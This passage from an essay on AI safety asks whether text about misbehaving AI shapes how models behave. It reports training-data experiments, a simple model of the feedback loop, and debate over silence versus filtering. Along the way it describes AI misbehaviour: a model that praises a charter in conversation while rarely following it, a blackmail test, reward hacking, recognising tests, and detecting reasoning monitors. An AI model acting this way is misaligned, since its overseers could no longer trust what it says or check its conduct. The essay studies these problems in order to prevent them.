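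When the two approaches later required different choices, the largest model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the second stage after changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheapest crew. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

They also tested rules that were in the documents but never came up in the later examples. The largest model followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't been trained on documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

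Most of these results would make sense if descriptions of AI mainly affect how models behave in situations that later training doesn't cover. Only a small part of the post-training in Tice and colleagues' study concerned safety, and that part dealt mostly with harmful user requests, so the models learned little from it about the dilemmas in the questions. Claude 4's training had the same kind of gap in tool use. Where later training contains even a few clear examples, as in the trading world, those examples can outweigh millions of words of description. OpenAI's result is harder to explain this way, because its model had no safety training and the documents still made no consistent difference outside the multiple-choice questions. The documents may have been too closely tied to those questions, or the reasoning training may have influenced the model's behavior more.

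### Closing the loop

All these experiments measure how descriptions affect behaviour. There is a loop only if behaviour also affects descriptions. Let $B$ be the percentage of test situations in which AI misbehaves, and $D$ the percentage of text about AI that shows it misbehaving. A simple model is

$$B = a + bD, \qquad D = c + dB$$

Here $a$ is the misbehaviour that would occur without any such text, and $c$ is the amount of such text people would write even if AI never misbehaved, as novelists did long before there were language models. The number $b$ is how many points $B$ rises when $D$ rises by one point, and $d$ is the reverse. Substituting one equation into the other gives

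$$B = \frac{a + bc}{1 - bd}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that $b$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.5, and that a series of popular films raises $c$ by 10 points. Misbehaviour in the next generation of models rises by 3 points. Reports about those models add 1.5 points to $D$, which adds another 0.45 points to misbehaviour in the generation after that. Each round is 15% as large as the one before, so the total effect is

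$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 1.18$$

times the first round. Misbehaviour ends up about 3.5 points higher instead of 3. With these numbers, the loop matters much less than the direct effect of the films, and it takes several generations of models to play out. With $b$ at 0.3, the rounds would stop shrinking only if each extra point of misbehaviour added more than three points to $D$.

The experiments measure $b$, but none of them measures $d$. Even $b$ isn't a single number. In Tice and colleagues' models, adding 1% of text about well-behaved AI lowered misalignment by 36 points, while the same amount of text about misbehaving AI raised it by only 6, and post-training changed both figures. To estimate $d$, researchers could compare web text from before and after a well-known incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, and see how much the share showing AI misbehaving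 had grown. They would also need to know how much of that text developers keep for training. (Models that train on text written by other models, and may get worse as a result, are a different problem, because there the trouble comes from who wrote the text and not from what it is about.)

The equations also leave out how developers respond. After the blackmail test, Anthropic changed its training, which amounts to lowering $a$. Suppose each extra point of $D$ worries developers enough that their fixes reduce misbehaviour by 0.5 points, while the text itself adds 0.3, for a net reduction of 0.2. Ten more points of alarming text would then lower misbehaviour by 2 points in the first round, and by slightly less once the loop had settled. The warnings would be self-defeating on balance, even though training on them would still make models misbehave more.

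### Silence, filters and better examples

After the reward-hacking experiment, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, advised people to limit public discussion of AI threats that are very new, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, but supported open discussion of everything else.

AI Futures Project disagreed in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, calling its own writing a drop in the ocean. The group had an obvious interest in the question, because its scenario *AI 2027* describes in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. Some arithmetic supports its claim. A 50,000-token scenario would be one ten-millionth of the web text that each of Tice and colleagues' models learned from, while the team's invented documents made up about 1%. Other people copy and discuss a famous scenario, but they would have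 to write about 100,000 times the scenario's length to reach that level.

AI Futures Project also argued that post-training matters much more than pretraining, and pointed out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant Anthropic had trained it to be. Claude 4 now looks like a poor example, given Anthropic's later explanation of the blackmail. The trading ships experiment is better evidence for the general point, because a few examples in later training reversed what the model had learned from documents.

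The group's best argument is that developers can remove such text from their training data if it turns out to be harmful. Silence would work only if every novelist and journalist cooperated, and it would keep warnings from the engineers and officials who could act on them. It would also keep researchers from checking each other's safety research, because none of it would be published.

How to clean the data is less clear. In Tice and colleagues' study, filtering helped much less than adding better examples. Doing both lowered misalignment from 9% to 4% before post-training, but after post-training the filtered model scored 16% and the unfiltered one 13%. The keyword filter was also crude, removing, for example, a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. A developer could build a more precise filter, but a model may still need to know about failures. A model that monitors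 other AI systems has to recognise deception, and a model that has never read about a harmful plan may not see why the plan is harmful. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI describe a system that considers a bad action and rejects it, so the model learns about both the action and its rejection.

Filtering may make more sense for narrow topics. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect monitoring.

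Turner has proposed ways to keep the knowledge while limiting its influence. In conditional pretraining, developers label good and bad text differently so they can later ask the model for only the good kind. In gradient routing, they confine what the model learns from chosen text to one part of its network, which they can switch off. Either method would let developers train a model on safety research instead of deciding in advance to withhold it, but Tice and colleagues tested neither.

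Adding examples of good AI behaviour to the training data is the best-supported remedy, but it is easy to overrate. OpenAI warns that such documents might make models better at recognising a test without improving their behaviour. A developer can't find out which has happened by asking the model, because the model that had stopped following the charter still gave favourable answers about it.

Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained a model on situations that closely resembled its tests. Training on 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Misbehaviour fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the model's ethical reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well on those tests and better on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training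 on situations close to a test can improve the score without making the model behave much better elsewhere. Developers who add stories about good AI therefore need to test the model on tasks that don't resemble the stories, preferably ones where it would gain something by behaving badly.
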